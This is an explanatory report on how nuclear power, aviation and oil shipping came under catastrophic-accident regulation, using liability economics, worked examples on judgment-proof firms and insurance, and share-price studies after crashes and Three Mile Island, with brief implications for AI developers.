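# How nuclear power, aviation and oil shipping came to be regulated for catastrophic accidents, and what this suggests for AI

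## How markets punish accidents, and how three industries came under regulation

A single accident in nuclear power, commercial aviation or oil shipping can cause more damage than the responsible firm can pay for. Governments now regulate all three industries heavily. A reactor or an airliner needs government approval before it may operate, the owner of a large tanker must show it can pay for a spill, and special laws set who compensates the victims and up to what amount. People drafting rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to look at these arrangements because an AI system might also cause far more harm than its developer could pay for.

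*Market discipline* is the pressure to be careful that a firm faces from customers, investors, insurers and lawsuits after an accident. *Regulatory discipline* comes from public rules, inspections, licences and penalties, and much of it applies before any harm occurs. The founding laws in the three industries fit badly with a common account of how regulation began, though part of that account is correct. It holds that the industries started out under market discipline and that regulators took over after disasters showed it was too weak.

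### Customers, investors, insurers and victims

Markets punish accidents most simply through lost sales. Consumers avoid a product they think is dangerous, or pay less for it. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) treat this as a strong force for widely sold goods such as cars and medicines. Researchers have studied several widely sold products, a small sample, and Polinsky and Shavell report that for these, lawsuits by customers brought no measurable gain in safety beyond what market forces and regulation already achieved. The argument about lost sales applies only to people who buy from the firm. A fisherman who loses a season to an oil spill, or a homeowner near a chemical factory that explodes, has no purchases to withhold. Economists call this third-party harm, meaning damage to people who are neither customers nor employees of the firm, and Polinsky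 and Shavell find the case for legal liability stronger there.

Investors can respond to an accident by selling their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise capital and reduces the wealth of managers who own stock. But investors react to what the accident will cost the company, so they take harm to strangers into account only if someone can make the company pay for it. Investors therefore mostly pass on pressure that comes from other sources.

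Insurers can raise the premium, demand better equipment, or refuse cover. They are unusual among the four because they can charge a firm for danger before anything goes wrong, if they can estimate the danger. Finally, victims can sue the firm.

All four channels work only if the firm survives, or at least has something left to lose. Customers cannot leave a company that has closed, a share price cannot fall below zero, an insurer can raise the premium only if the client renews, and victims who win in court can collect only from the remaining assets. Bankruptcy is also a punishment, and owners will take some trouble to avoid it, but they can lose no more than the firm is worth. The owners of a $1 billion firm lose $1 billion whether the accident does $2 billion of damage or $200 billion.

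### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

The compensation victims can win depends on the legal rule. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economic theory, describes the two main rules. Under *negligence*, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the standard courts set, called due care. Under *strict liability*, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

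The theory compares the cost of care with the harm that care prevents. If a firm spends *x* on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* is the harm, then the total expected cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

Suppose an accident would do $10 million of damage and has a 2 percent chance of happening in a year, an expected loss of $200,000. A safety system costing $50,000 a year would halve the chance. The total cost would then fall to $150,000 (the system plus an expected loss of $100,000), so the system is worth having. A strictly liable firm buys it because it bears the whole cost. A firm under the negligence rule also buys it, provided that courts count the system as due care, because the firm is then not liable for the accident.

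The two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to run the plant at all. Suppose the plant earns $120,000 a year before these costs. Under strict liability the owner faces $150,000 of costs and closes it. Under negligence the owner pays only the $50,000 for the safety system and keeps the plant open, leaving the neighbours to bear $100,000 of expected harm. Shavell shows more generally that negligence can produce the right amount of care and still leave too much of the dangerous activity. Strict liability is also easier for a court to apply, because the court needs to measure only the harm. Under negligence the court must work out the best level of care, which is hard when the technology is new.

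Both results assume that the injurer can pay *h*. Company law often makes this false. Under *limited liability*, shareholders can lose only what they put into a company, so creditors and accident victims cannot pursue them for the rest. If the plant in the example belongs to a company with $4 million of assets and no insurance, the victims bear $6 million of the damage. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a party "judgment proof" if its assets and insurance together cannot cover what it legally owes.

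Liability insurance narrows the gap. The firm pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays victims up to a limit set in the policy. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a $10 million claim, a premium that just covers the risk is $100,000, plus the insurer's expenses. An insurer that can observe how careful its clients are will charge careful ones less, which gives firms some of the incentive to take care that the threat of a lawsuit would. Otherwise, it has to charge careful and careless clients the same, and insured firms have less reason to take care because someone else bears the loss, a problem called *moral hazard*. The firm must still cover damages above the policy limit from its own assets. Ordinary insurers don't cover some risks at all. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which fall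 under a separate scheme.

### The founding laws

| Industry | Early regime | Accident or fear that changed it | Founding laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (U.S.) | Government monopoly from 1946 | Fear of a reactor accident too costly for private insurers | Atomic Energy Act of 1954; Price-Anderson Act of 1957 |
| Aviation (U.S.) | No federal licensing of pilots or aircraft before 1926 | Public doubts about flying in the 1920s; midair collisions, above all the one over the Grand Canyon in 1956 | Air Commerce Act of 1926; Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938; Federal Aviation Act of 1958 |
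| Oil shipping | Limited liability for shipowners, in U.S. law from 1851 | Tanker spills, from the *Torrey Canyon* in 1967 to the *Exxon Valdez* in 1989 | International conventions of 1969 and 1971; U.S. Oil Pollution Act of 1990 |

**Nuclear power** never had an unregulated market. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not allow private commercial use of the technology. Congress opened the field to companies in 1954, which *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes mostly to fear of losing technological leadership and prestige to Britain and the Soviet Union. The 1954 act also required companies to get a permit before building a reactor and a licence before loading fuel.

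The regulator was not a counterweight to the industry either. Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission to promote nuclear power, regulate it and run the weapons programme. Walker and Wellock, writing as staff historians at the commission's successor, recount that in 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company resolve the open questions before operating the plant.

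Market pressure on nuclear power was stronger in the 1950s than the usual account suggests. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get. An estimate reported by EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles, put the toll of a severe accident at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 serious injuries and about $7 billion in property damage, more than a hundred times that cover. The chairman of Consolidated Edison said the company would not start its Indian Point plant near New York until someone solved the insurance problem. A General Electric manager told Congress that without a law addressing the problem, his company would stop work on a reactor it was already building in Illinois. Walker and Wellock report that five companies or groups had announced plans to build reactors by August 1955, so EBSCO overstates the pressure when it says that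 fear of such an accident kept every company from building. Companies were willing to start projects but much less willing to run a reactor without more cover.

Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which put a government guarantee behind the private policies and capped total liability. Walker and Wellock judge it "largely promotional in motivation". Insurers and boards of directors had thus held the industry back before any accident, and the government removed that restraint. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, wants Congress to repeal the act and return safety and insurance to private parties. Testimony from the 1950s suggests that a purely private market would have run very few reactors at the time. Nobody tested whether private insurers would have made those few safe.

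**Airlines and aircraft makers** asked for regulation. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, industry leaders urged Congress to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission adds that they wanted to build public confidence, and that their opponents distrusted federal interference or preferred to leave the matter to the states. In a way, this was market discipline. Passengers could refuse to fly and had little means of telling a sound aircraft from a bad one, so a government certificate gave them a reason to buy a ticket. The first rules, issued on the last day of 1926, required licences for pilots, mechanics and aircraft engaged in interstate or foreign commerce, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the FAA's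 profile of the first federal aviation regulator. Under these rules the government also issued its first *type certificate*, the approval of an aircraft design, to a three-seat open biplane.

Economic concerns played a larger part in the regulation of aviation. The U.S. Congress' *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938* (1938) opens by linking the development of aviation to its safety and regulation, and it gave a new authority control over fares and routes. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the government had concluded that price competition left airlines too poor to buy safer and larger aircraft. *Transport*, a report in Time magazine that year, describes an industry delighted with the new law. The board that later took over control of routes refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service before the mid-1970s, so the established airlines got protection from competitors along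 with the safety rules.

The accident usually credited with creating the modern system happened on June 30, 1956, when a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, a study of the accident, describes how it happened. United's flight plan put it at 21,000 feet and TWA's at 19,000. TWA's crew asked for 21,000, and controllers refused because United was there. They then cleared TWA to fly at least 1,000 feet above the clouds, which put it at 21,000 feet anyway, now under visual rules that made each crew responsible for spotting other aircraft. About eighteen minutes before the collision, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports showing that both aircraft were at 21,000 feet and due to cross the same line at 10:31. The procedures didn't require a warning in that airspace,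 and the controller didn't give one.

Investigators found that both flights had kept to the rules, so the collision is a poor example of a careless firm escaping punishment. The missing safeguard was control of the airspace between airports, a shared service that no single airline could supply. Airlines had set up the first three air traffic control centres in the 1930s, with official encouragement, and the government took them over in 1936. Reform was also under way before the collision. A report commissioned in 1955 had described a critical need for better traffic management, and President Eisenhower had already appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to draw up a plan. Earlier collisions had given enough warning. A chronology from the FAA (2022) counts 65 midair collisions in the United States from 1950 through 1955, and the agency's accident study counts 80, none of them between two large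 airliners.

The disaster added urgency and increased federal funds for airway facilities from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $75 million in fiscal 1957. In November 1957 the airlines' trade association endorsed an independent federal agency to write safety rules and manage the airspace. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 created the agency.

**Oil shipping** fits the common story least well in its early history. Congress capped shipowners' liability in 1851, eight years before the first successful American oil well, to help American owners compete with foreign fleets that had similar protection. The law had therefore weakened the threat of lawsuits long before large tankers arrived. After the spills, governments tightened the rules for ships, made owners liable without proof of fault, and set up funds to pay victims. Much of this reform strengthened a market channel that the earlier law had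 weakened. The common story fits best at the end, when the industry did resist: shipping companies threatened to boycott American ports over the 1990 law.

### What remains of the story

Controls that apply before an accident grew in all three industries, for a good economic reason. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* lists four factors that determine whether lawsuits or rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Firms often know their own equipment better than an official does, which favours liability. Rules work better when the damage would exceed the firm's assets, or when the harm is so scattered or slow to appear that nobody sues. The Grand Canyon collision suggests another reason for rules, the need for common systems, which has little to do with anyone's ability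 to pay.

All three industries ended up with a mixture of liability and safety regulation, rather than one replacing the other. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* finds that neither is better in general, because regulators lack information and liability deters less when injurers cannot pay or may never be sued. Using both is usually best. Control has moved in both directions between markets and regulators. In 1978 Congress began to return decisions about airline fares and routes to the market, while federal safety rules stayed in force.

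## Why the threat of damages weakens when harm exceeds a firm's assets

Owners can lose no more than their firm is worth, so the victims of a very large accident are only partly compensated. Because the owners know about this limit beforehand, their firm also spends less on preventing such an accident than it would without the limit.

Let *x* again be yearly spending on care and *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident. Write *H* for the harm and *A* for the firm's assets. The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. An uninsured firm under strict liability minimises something else:

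*x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*H*, *A*),

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the two amounts. While *H* is below *A*, the two expressions are identical, and the firm chooses the care that is best for everyone. Once *H* exceeds *A*, the harm drops out of the firm's calculation altogether. The firm keeps adding care until one more dollar of it reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. For society that point comes when −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1, and for the firm when −*p*′(*x*)*A* = 1, where *p*′(*x*) is the change in the probability for each extra unit of care. Each additional dollar normally buys less safety than the last, so the firm stops sooner. It stops at the same place whether *H* is twice *A* or a thousand times *A*.

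### A worked example

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe at a plant is *p*(*x*) = 0.02/(1 + *x*), with all money in millions of dollars. With no care at all, the plant has an accident once in 50 years on average. The harm is 50,000 and the firm's assets are 2,000. (These numbers make the arithmetic easy and describe no real plant.)

Society's cost is *x* + 1,000/(1 + *x*), which is lowest when (1 + *x*)² = 1,000, or when the firm spends about $30.6 million a year on care. The firm's own cost is *x* + 40/(1 + *x*), which is lowest when (1 + *x*)² = 40, so it spends only about $5.3 million. This makes an accident five times as likely, raising the chance from 0.06 percent a year to 0.32 percent. The firm saves $25 million a year on care, while expected damage rises by $126 million a year.

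The same calculation gives the firm's choice at other levels of wealth, with the harm fixed at $50 billion:

| Firm's assets | Yearly spending on care | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million or less | nothing | 50 years |
| $500 million | $2.2 million | 158 years |
| $2 billion | $5.3 million | 316 years |
| $10 billion | $13.1 million | 707 years |
| $50 billion | $30.6 million | 1,581 years |

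Shavell proved in a 1986 paper that, in general, injurers under strict liability take no care if their assets fall below some threshold, and that above it care rises with wealth. If the harm doubled to $100 billion, the best level of spending on care would rise to about $43.7 million, but the firm with $2 billion in assets would still spend $5.3 million.

The firm also runs plants that it should close. Care and its own expected loss cost the firm $11.6 million a year, so if the plant earns $40 million a year before these costs, the owners will keep it open. But the plant costs society $163 million a year at the firm's level of care, and even with the best care it would cost $62 million, which is more than it earns.

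When harm exceeds a firm's assets, a negligence rule gives the firm a somewhat stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. A firm that takes due care owes nothing under the negligence rule, so spending the last dollar needed to meet the standard removes its whole liability. Under strict liability, that dollar only makes an accident slightly less likely. In the example, due care costs $30.6 million. The firm with $2 billion would still choose to be negligent, because that would cost it only $11.6 million. A firm with $12.5 billion, a quarter of the harm, would find it cheaper to comply, whereas under strict liability it would need the full $50 billion to take as much care. The advantage of negligence disappears if courts cannot tell what due care is, which is likely with a new technology.

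### What insurance can restore

Suppose the law makes the firm insure the full $50 billion, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the claims it expects. If the insurer can observe the firm's care and price accordingly, the premium is *p*(*x*) · 50,000. The firm's yearly cost becomes *x* + *p*(*x*) · 50,000, the same as society's cost. To minimize this cost, the firm spends $30.6 million on care and pays a premium of $31.6 million.

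If the insurer cannot observe how careful the firm is, it has to charge a fixed premium, *F*. The firm's cost is then *x* + *F*, which is lowest when it spends nothing on care. The chance of an accident rises to 2 percent a year, more than six times what it was without insurance. An insurer that foresaw this would charge $1 billion a year, half the firm's assets. Compulsory insurance can therefore make firms less careful than they would be with only their own assets at risk. The premium would still discourage firms from running plants, since few plants earn enough to pay it.

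In practice, insurers can observe some of a client's precautions but not all of them. Shavell notes that they can check fairly cheaply whether a utility has installed a safety device, but may find it hard to judge how well it trains its operators. An insurer that can observe little may leave the client to bear part of each loss, which preserves some incentive to prevent accidents but leaves the client only partly insured.

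A firm in this position will rarely choose to buy full insurance. In the example, insurance would raise the firm's yearly cost from $11.6 million to $62 million, and 96 cents of each premium dollar would pay for damage the firm could otherwise leave with the victims. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about average outcomes, buys no insurance if the harm exceeds its assets. A risk-averse firm, which would pay extra for certainty, buys insurance only if its assets are above some threshold, so the firms least able to compensate victims are also the least willing to insure.

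Governments can instead require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. This improves incentives but excludes some firms that ought to operate, a tradeoff that *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines. An earlier paper by Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but so rarely that the expected loss is about $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would shut out an owner who could easily pay for the expected loss. Lawmakers could also ban liability insurance, as the Soviet Union did, so that firms keep their own money at stake. Or they could make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, which helps if the parent has assets to lose and some control over the subsidiary.

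### Evidence from oil wells and chemical plants

A Texas law passed in June 2001 provided a test of compulsory cover. It required oil and gas producers to post a bond, a guarantee bought from an insurer or bank that pays the state if the producer fails to clean up. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the bond's price depended on a driller's finances and safety record, much like the premium tied to care in the model. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to compare what happened to small and large firms.

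The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil industry, applied the rule when each firm renewed its yearly licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The commission assigns the renewal months, so firms could not choose when to comply, which makes the rule's effect easier to isolate. Boomhower estimates that about 15 percent of producers left the industry in that year, compared with 9 percent the year before. The share was 28 percent among the smallest fifth of firms and 7 percent among the largest fifth, where it was unchanged from the year before.

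Before the change, departing firms left behind about 16 wells a month with nobody to seal them. Afterward they left about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25 percent overall and by a third among the smallest 80 percent of firms, but did not change meaningfully among large drillers. Well blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by about 69 percent per active drilling rig. Blowouts are rare, and Boomhower could not reliably match them to individual firms, so that estimate compares the whole state before and after the change. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated drop to 51 percent.

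These results fit both predictions of the model, too little care and too much activity. They do not show how much each problem contributed, because some firms improved their practices while many of those with the worst records left, and larger firms took over most of their production. The businesses were also tiny, with four in five having yearly revenue below about $1.05 million in 2010 dollars, and an insurer can cover the cost of sealing a few wells far more easily than the cost of a reactor accident.

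The Texas rule did not fully solve the problem either. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports nearly 8,900 wells in the state whose owners are bankrupt or no longer exist. Bonds are often too small. Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, compared bond requirements in 13 states with the average cost of sealing an abandoned well and found them insufficient in 11. With a bond of size *B*, the firm and its guarantor together can pay at most *A* + *B*, and the victims or the state still bear any harm beyond that.

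Firms can also transfer a hazard to a company with fewer assets to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, traced sales of hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent of wells change operator in a typical year, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a sale, idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than those that had not. Some sales have an innocent explanation, since small companies with lower costs can keep a weak well producing for longer, but this is a weaker explanation for wells that produce nothing and remain unsealed.

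Akey and Appel studied a change in the other direction, a court ruling that reduced what parent companies could lose. Under the U.S. Superfund law, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Some federal appeals courts had held a parent company liable if it controlled a subsidiary, or merely had the ability to. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected those tests and made a parent liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting facility. The ruling gave parents in some parts of the country protection that parents elsewhere already had.

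Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Over the next five years, plants in the newly protected regions increased toxic emissions to the ground by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. Measures to reduce pollution in the production process, such as modified equipment, fell by 15 to 17 percent. Output and employment hardly changed, so the increase in emissions appears to have come from spending less on care rather than producing more. It was concentrated in subsidiaries less able to pay, which is where a parent's liability matters.

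This is good evidence that liability affects spending on care, although it concerns routine pollution rather than sudden disasters. The change of 5 to 9 percent is much smaller than the fivefold difference in the worked example, but the two figures measure different things. The ruling removed one layer of liability from firms that still faced other rules, while the example compares no shortfall with a very large one.

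Companies may also reorganise before anything goes wrong. Akey and Appel cite a 1990 argument by Ringleb and Wiggins that the risk of very large liabilities encourages firms to split off hazardous stages of production. A smaller company doing the same dangerous work has fewer assets for victims to claim. In more recent research, described in the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*, each additional corporate layer was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. That is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier businesses may have other reasons to use more layers.

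### Other reasons the penalty falls short

A firm that can afford to pay damages may still never pay them, because nobody can prove that it caused the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate this problem from insolvency, which earlier writers had often treated together with it. The two problems need different remedies. If a firm causes $1 billion of harm and has a one in two chance of escaping suit, a court can restore the incentive by awarding $2 billion when the firm is sued successfully. This works if the firm has $2 billion. In the worked example, the firm already loses everything, so doubling the award adds no incentive. A one in two chance of escape cuts its spending on care from $5.3 million to $3.5 million.

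Delay has a similar effect. A payment of $2 billion due in 20 years is worth only about $520 million today to a firm that discounts the future at 7 percent a year. If the firm treated that as the loss at stake, it would spend $2.2 million on care. A court can add interest to an award, but the firm still can't pay more than it owns by then, and in two decades it can pay out its profits or close. Many sites covered by the Superfund law are abandoned or no longer operating. The cleanup at Love Canal, the waste dump in New York state that prompted the law, took 21 years and cost $400 million.

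Managers make a firm's decisions, but most of them do not own it. A manager who skimps on safety may collect bonuses for years and lose their job if an accident happens. Pay that rewards volatility makes this worse. A stock option, for example, gains value when the share price rises but cannot fall below zero. Akey and Appel found that companies with this kind of executive pay drove the increase in pollution. Bankruptcy may also leave managers unharmed. *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*, an investigation by the American newsroom ProPublica, describes how a company called Remnant bought several hundred ageing wells and filed for bankruptcy within four years, while its leaders moved assets and debts among companies they managed. Courts can impose criminal penalties on such people, but doing so is expensive.

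All of this assumes that firms estimate the danger correctly. When their estimates differ, competition favours firms that underestimate it. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize. Suppose one company in the worked example believes that the risk is a tenth of its true size. It spends only $1 million on care and estimates the plant's accident costs at $3 million a year, while a company that judges the risk correctly estimates them at $11.6 million. The optimistic company can undercut its rival by more than $8 million a year and expand, but its true risk is one accident a century, about three times the rival's.

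A firm that underestimates its risk of a catastrophe may not be deterred by having more assets to lose, because it expects to keep them. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, makes this argument about AI developers and proposes compulsory insurance partly as a remedy. The firm would then have to pay a premium this year based on the insurer's estimate of a distant loss, not its own. Insurers can also be too optimistic, and when they compete, the one with the lowest estimate gets the business. Trout expects insurers of very large risks to pool their capacity, which would weaken the pressure to estimate low, and notes that insurers tend to charge extra when a risk is uncertain. The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory, not on a measured difference between firms that grew and firms that didn't.

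### Whether fear of ruin fills the gap

Firms may fear bankruptcy enough to take more care than the formula predicts, because they can also lose valuable things that victims could never collect, such as their reputation, operating licence and future profits. If the $2 billion firm would lose $6 billion in all, it spends about $10 million on care instead of $5.3 million, but $10 million is still only a third of the best amount.

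Risk aversion also pushes a firm towards more care. Shavell notes that a risk-averse injurer whose assets just equal the harm would presumably take more care than is efficient. Fear of ruin can be roughly represented by multiplying the firm's loss by some number *k*, so that it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*kA*. The firm then takes the best level of care if *k* = *H*/*A*. If it has $2 billion of assets, its owners need to dread the loss 1.5 times as much as its money value when the harm is $3 billion, and 25 times as much when the harm is $50 billion. The objection is therefore reasonable when the harm slightly exceeds the firm's assets, but weak for catastrophes.

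How much a firm fears ruin also depends on its owners and its finances. An owner whose whole wealth is in one company has much more reason to fear its failure than shareholders with small stakes in hundreds of companies. Firms already close to failure may even take more risks, since they have little left to lose. Akey and Appel found larger increases in pollution among plants whose parent companies were near financial distress, though they acknowledge that other research on whether distressed firms take more risks has produced mixed results. Many Texas drillers were very small businesses, which one would expect to fear ruin strongly, yet their violations still fell once they had to buy bonds.

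A firm that expects to lose all its assets may also spend too much on safety, because victims can no longer claim the money it has spent. Shavell avoided this complication by treating care as effort instead of money, an assumption that *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) also considers. The effect matters when accidents are likely. In the worked example, allowing for it raises the firm's spending by less than $2,000 a year.

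### When to use liability, rules or both

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* weighs four factors, which don't all favour the same approach to catastrophic accidents. A firm's inability to pay for the harm and its chance of escaping suit favour regulation. Administrative cost favours liability, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors must be paid every year. The firm's better knowledge of its plant also favours liability, but less than usual when accidents are so rare that the firm has little experience of them.

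The worked example shows roughly how well a regulator must understand the industry. Suppose officials wrongly believe that $20 million is the best level of care and require it. With $50 billion of harm, the mistake costs society about $5 million a year compared with the ideal, while relying on the $2 billion firm's fear of lawsuits would cost $101 million. If the harm is only $3 billion, liability alone produces nearly the right care and costs society about $0.3 million a year, while the same $20 million rule costs more than $8 million. So the less a firm can pay relative to the harm, the less a regulator needs to know to do better than liability.

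This fits Shavell's observation that liability mostly governs ordinary accidents, while major hazards to health and the environment are regulated directly. It also explains why liability and regulation work well together. A regulator that cannot tell which plants are most dangerous can set a minimum safety standard that is reasonable for nearly all of them. Liability then gives firms that know more about their risks, and have enough assets to pay damages, a reason to exceed that standard.

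Even a firm that obeys safety rules doesn't pay for the risk that remains. If a perfectly informed regulator required $30.6 million of care, the $2 billion firm would face total costs of about $31.9 million a year, including its own expected loss. It would therefore keep open the plant that earns $40 million, although the plant costs society $62 million. To make the firm close it, the government would have to refuse permission to operate or charge for the remaining risk through compulsory insurance or a tax.

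## What investors, customers and courts did to firms after major accidents

In theory, a firm that causes a catastrophe bears only part of the harm. Past accidents give some idea of how large that part is. Courts and companies publish many of the payments, but economists usually estimate the cost of lost customers and more expensive loans from the firm's share price, which should fall by about as much as investors expect the accident to cost the company.

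### Reading a penalty from share prices

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to any accident. An *event study* isolates the accident's effect by estimating what the shares would have returned without it. Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*, applies the standard equation to American electric utilities. In simplified notation it is

*R* = *α* + *βM* + *γD* + error,

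where *R* is the return on the firm's shares on a given day and *M* is the return on the whole market. The researcher estimates *α*, the firm's usual return when the market stands still, and *β*, how strongly its shares follow the market. *D* equals 1 on the days when investors are absorbing the news and 0 on all others. That makes *γ* the average daily return that the market cannot account for, called the *abnormal return*.

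Suppose a firm has an *α* of zero and a *β* of 0.5, and the market drops 2 percent on the day after an accident. The equation predicts that the firm's shares will fall 1 percent. If they fall 7 percent, the abnormal return is −6 percent. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $600 million.

The $600 million includes every cost that investors foresee, from damages and fines to lost sales, and the method alone cannot separate these costs. The figure leaves out any harm that the company will never have to pay for.

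### Airlines and aircraft makers

Airline passengers seem to have done little to punish carriers for crashes, though they are better placed to do so than most people, because crashes make the news everywhere and on many routes another carrier sells a similar ticket. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, estimated how far demand fell below its expected level after accidents, because insurers cover most of the direct costs of a crash but not the loss of customers. They found little or no drop before Congress deregulated fares, and only weak signs of one after later crashes.

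The airlines' shares lost a statistically significant amount of value, but the loss was small compared with the accident's total cost to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, give the average loss in that study as $4.5 million. Even if one values a life at only $1 million, a crash that kills 100 people does $100 million of harm, so the shareholders' loss would be less than 5 percent of the harm.

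That comparison makes the pressure on airlines look weaker than it was. Insurers pay the victims' families, and airlines pay premiums every year whether or not they have a crash. The fall in an airline's share price after a crash reflects only costs beyond those premiums, such as a later increase in them. How much incentive airlines still have to prevent crashes depends on whether insurers can tell careful airlines from careless ones.

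Moses and Savage also estimate that the temporary loss of demand equals about 15 percent of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. This is hard to reconcile with a $4.5 million fall in share value, even allowing for what an airline saves when fewer people fly. The demand figure is probably the less reliable of the two, since Borenstein and Zimmerman found that demand responded only weakly to accidents.

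Passengers also seem to stop avoiding a type of aircraft soon after a crash. *After the Crash* used market shares to test whether travellers switched to other types after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979. It found that resistance to flying the DC-10 was undetectable less than a year after the accident.

Aircraft makers lost more than airlines did. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that a manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in share value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Chalk tried to separate out the costs of regulation and lawsuits, and concluded that they could not explain the whole loss. Makers probably lost more than airlines because their customers are airlines, whose engineers can judge a design far better than passengers can. A structural flaw may also affect every aircraft of the same type, whereas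 one pilot's mistake is weak evidence about the next flight.

But an airline can switch manufacturers only if another one can supply it. Boeing and Airbus together hold 88 percent of the airliner market, according to the University of St. Thomas' *Economics of a Tragedy*. For an airline that lost confidence in Boeing after the two 737 MAX crashes, the only realistic alternative was to wait for Airbus to build the aircraft. The second crash, in March 2019, killed all 157 people on board. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, at first defended it, then grounded it three days after the crash under pressure from safety officials around the world. The grounding stopped Boeing from delivering new aircraft and left airlines with idle fleets, for which they could seek compensation. Part of the cost therefore reached Boeing through its customers, even though a regulator's order had caused it.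 An event study would have trouble separating how much of such a loss came from the market and how much from the regulator.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, wrecked a reactor that had recently entered service. Its owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), had about $5 billion of assets (GAO 1980). GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, estimated that cleanup and repair would cost $500 million to $600 million. GPU also spent $233 million in the first year on replacement electricity, much of it generated from oil, which cost about twelve times as much per kilowatt-hour as nuclear fuel.

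GPU cut its dividend and told shareholders in May 1979 that it faced bankruptcy unless the government helped. Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, added up the abnormal returns on its shares week by week. The sum was about −122 percent after a year and −87 percent after 60 weeks. (It can go below −100 percent because each week's percentage applies to whatever value is left.)

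The loss was no longer statistically significant under a second method, which allowed for the possibility that the accident had made the shares riskier. This is only weak evidence that investors did not react, because the test could miss even a collapse in the share price. The standard deviation of GPU's weekly returns had risen fourfold, to nearly 8 percent. Over 60 weeks, that gives a margin of error of roughly 2 percentage points a week, which is larger than the average weekly loss of about 1.4 points.

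Researchers disagree about whether investors also punished other utilities. Aktar reports that a 1983 study by Bowen, Castanias and Daley followed 83 of them for five weeks and found that their shares fell by an average of 4 percent relative to the market. The fall was 6.6 percent for utilities with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear plants, and 6.9 percent for those that owned reactors from the same manufacturer as the one in the accident. Chen and colleagues found almost no effect on 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities over 60 weeks. The five-week study is more convincing, because ordinary fluctuations in the nuclear group's shares add up to roughly 7 percent over 60 weeks, enough to hide losses of that size.

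Aktar studied share prices after Three Mile Island and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and found larger losses among nuclear utilities that already had trouble with the NRC or whose reactors stood near large populations. Investors could evidently tell riskier utilities from safer ones. But they may have feared new rules as much as new accidents, since regulators were likely to scrutinize the same plants most closely.

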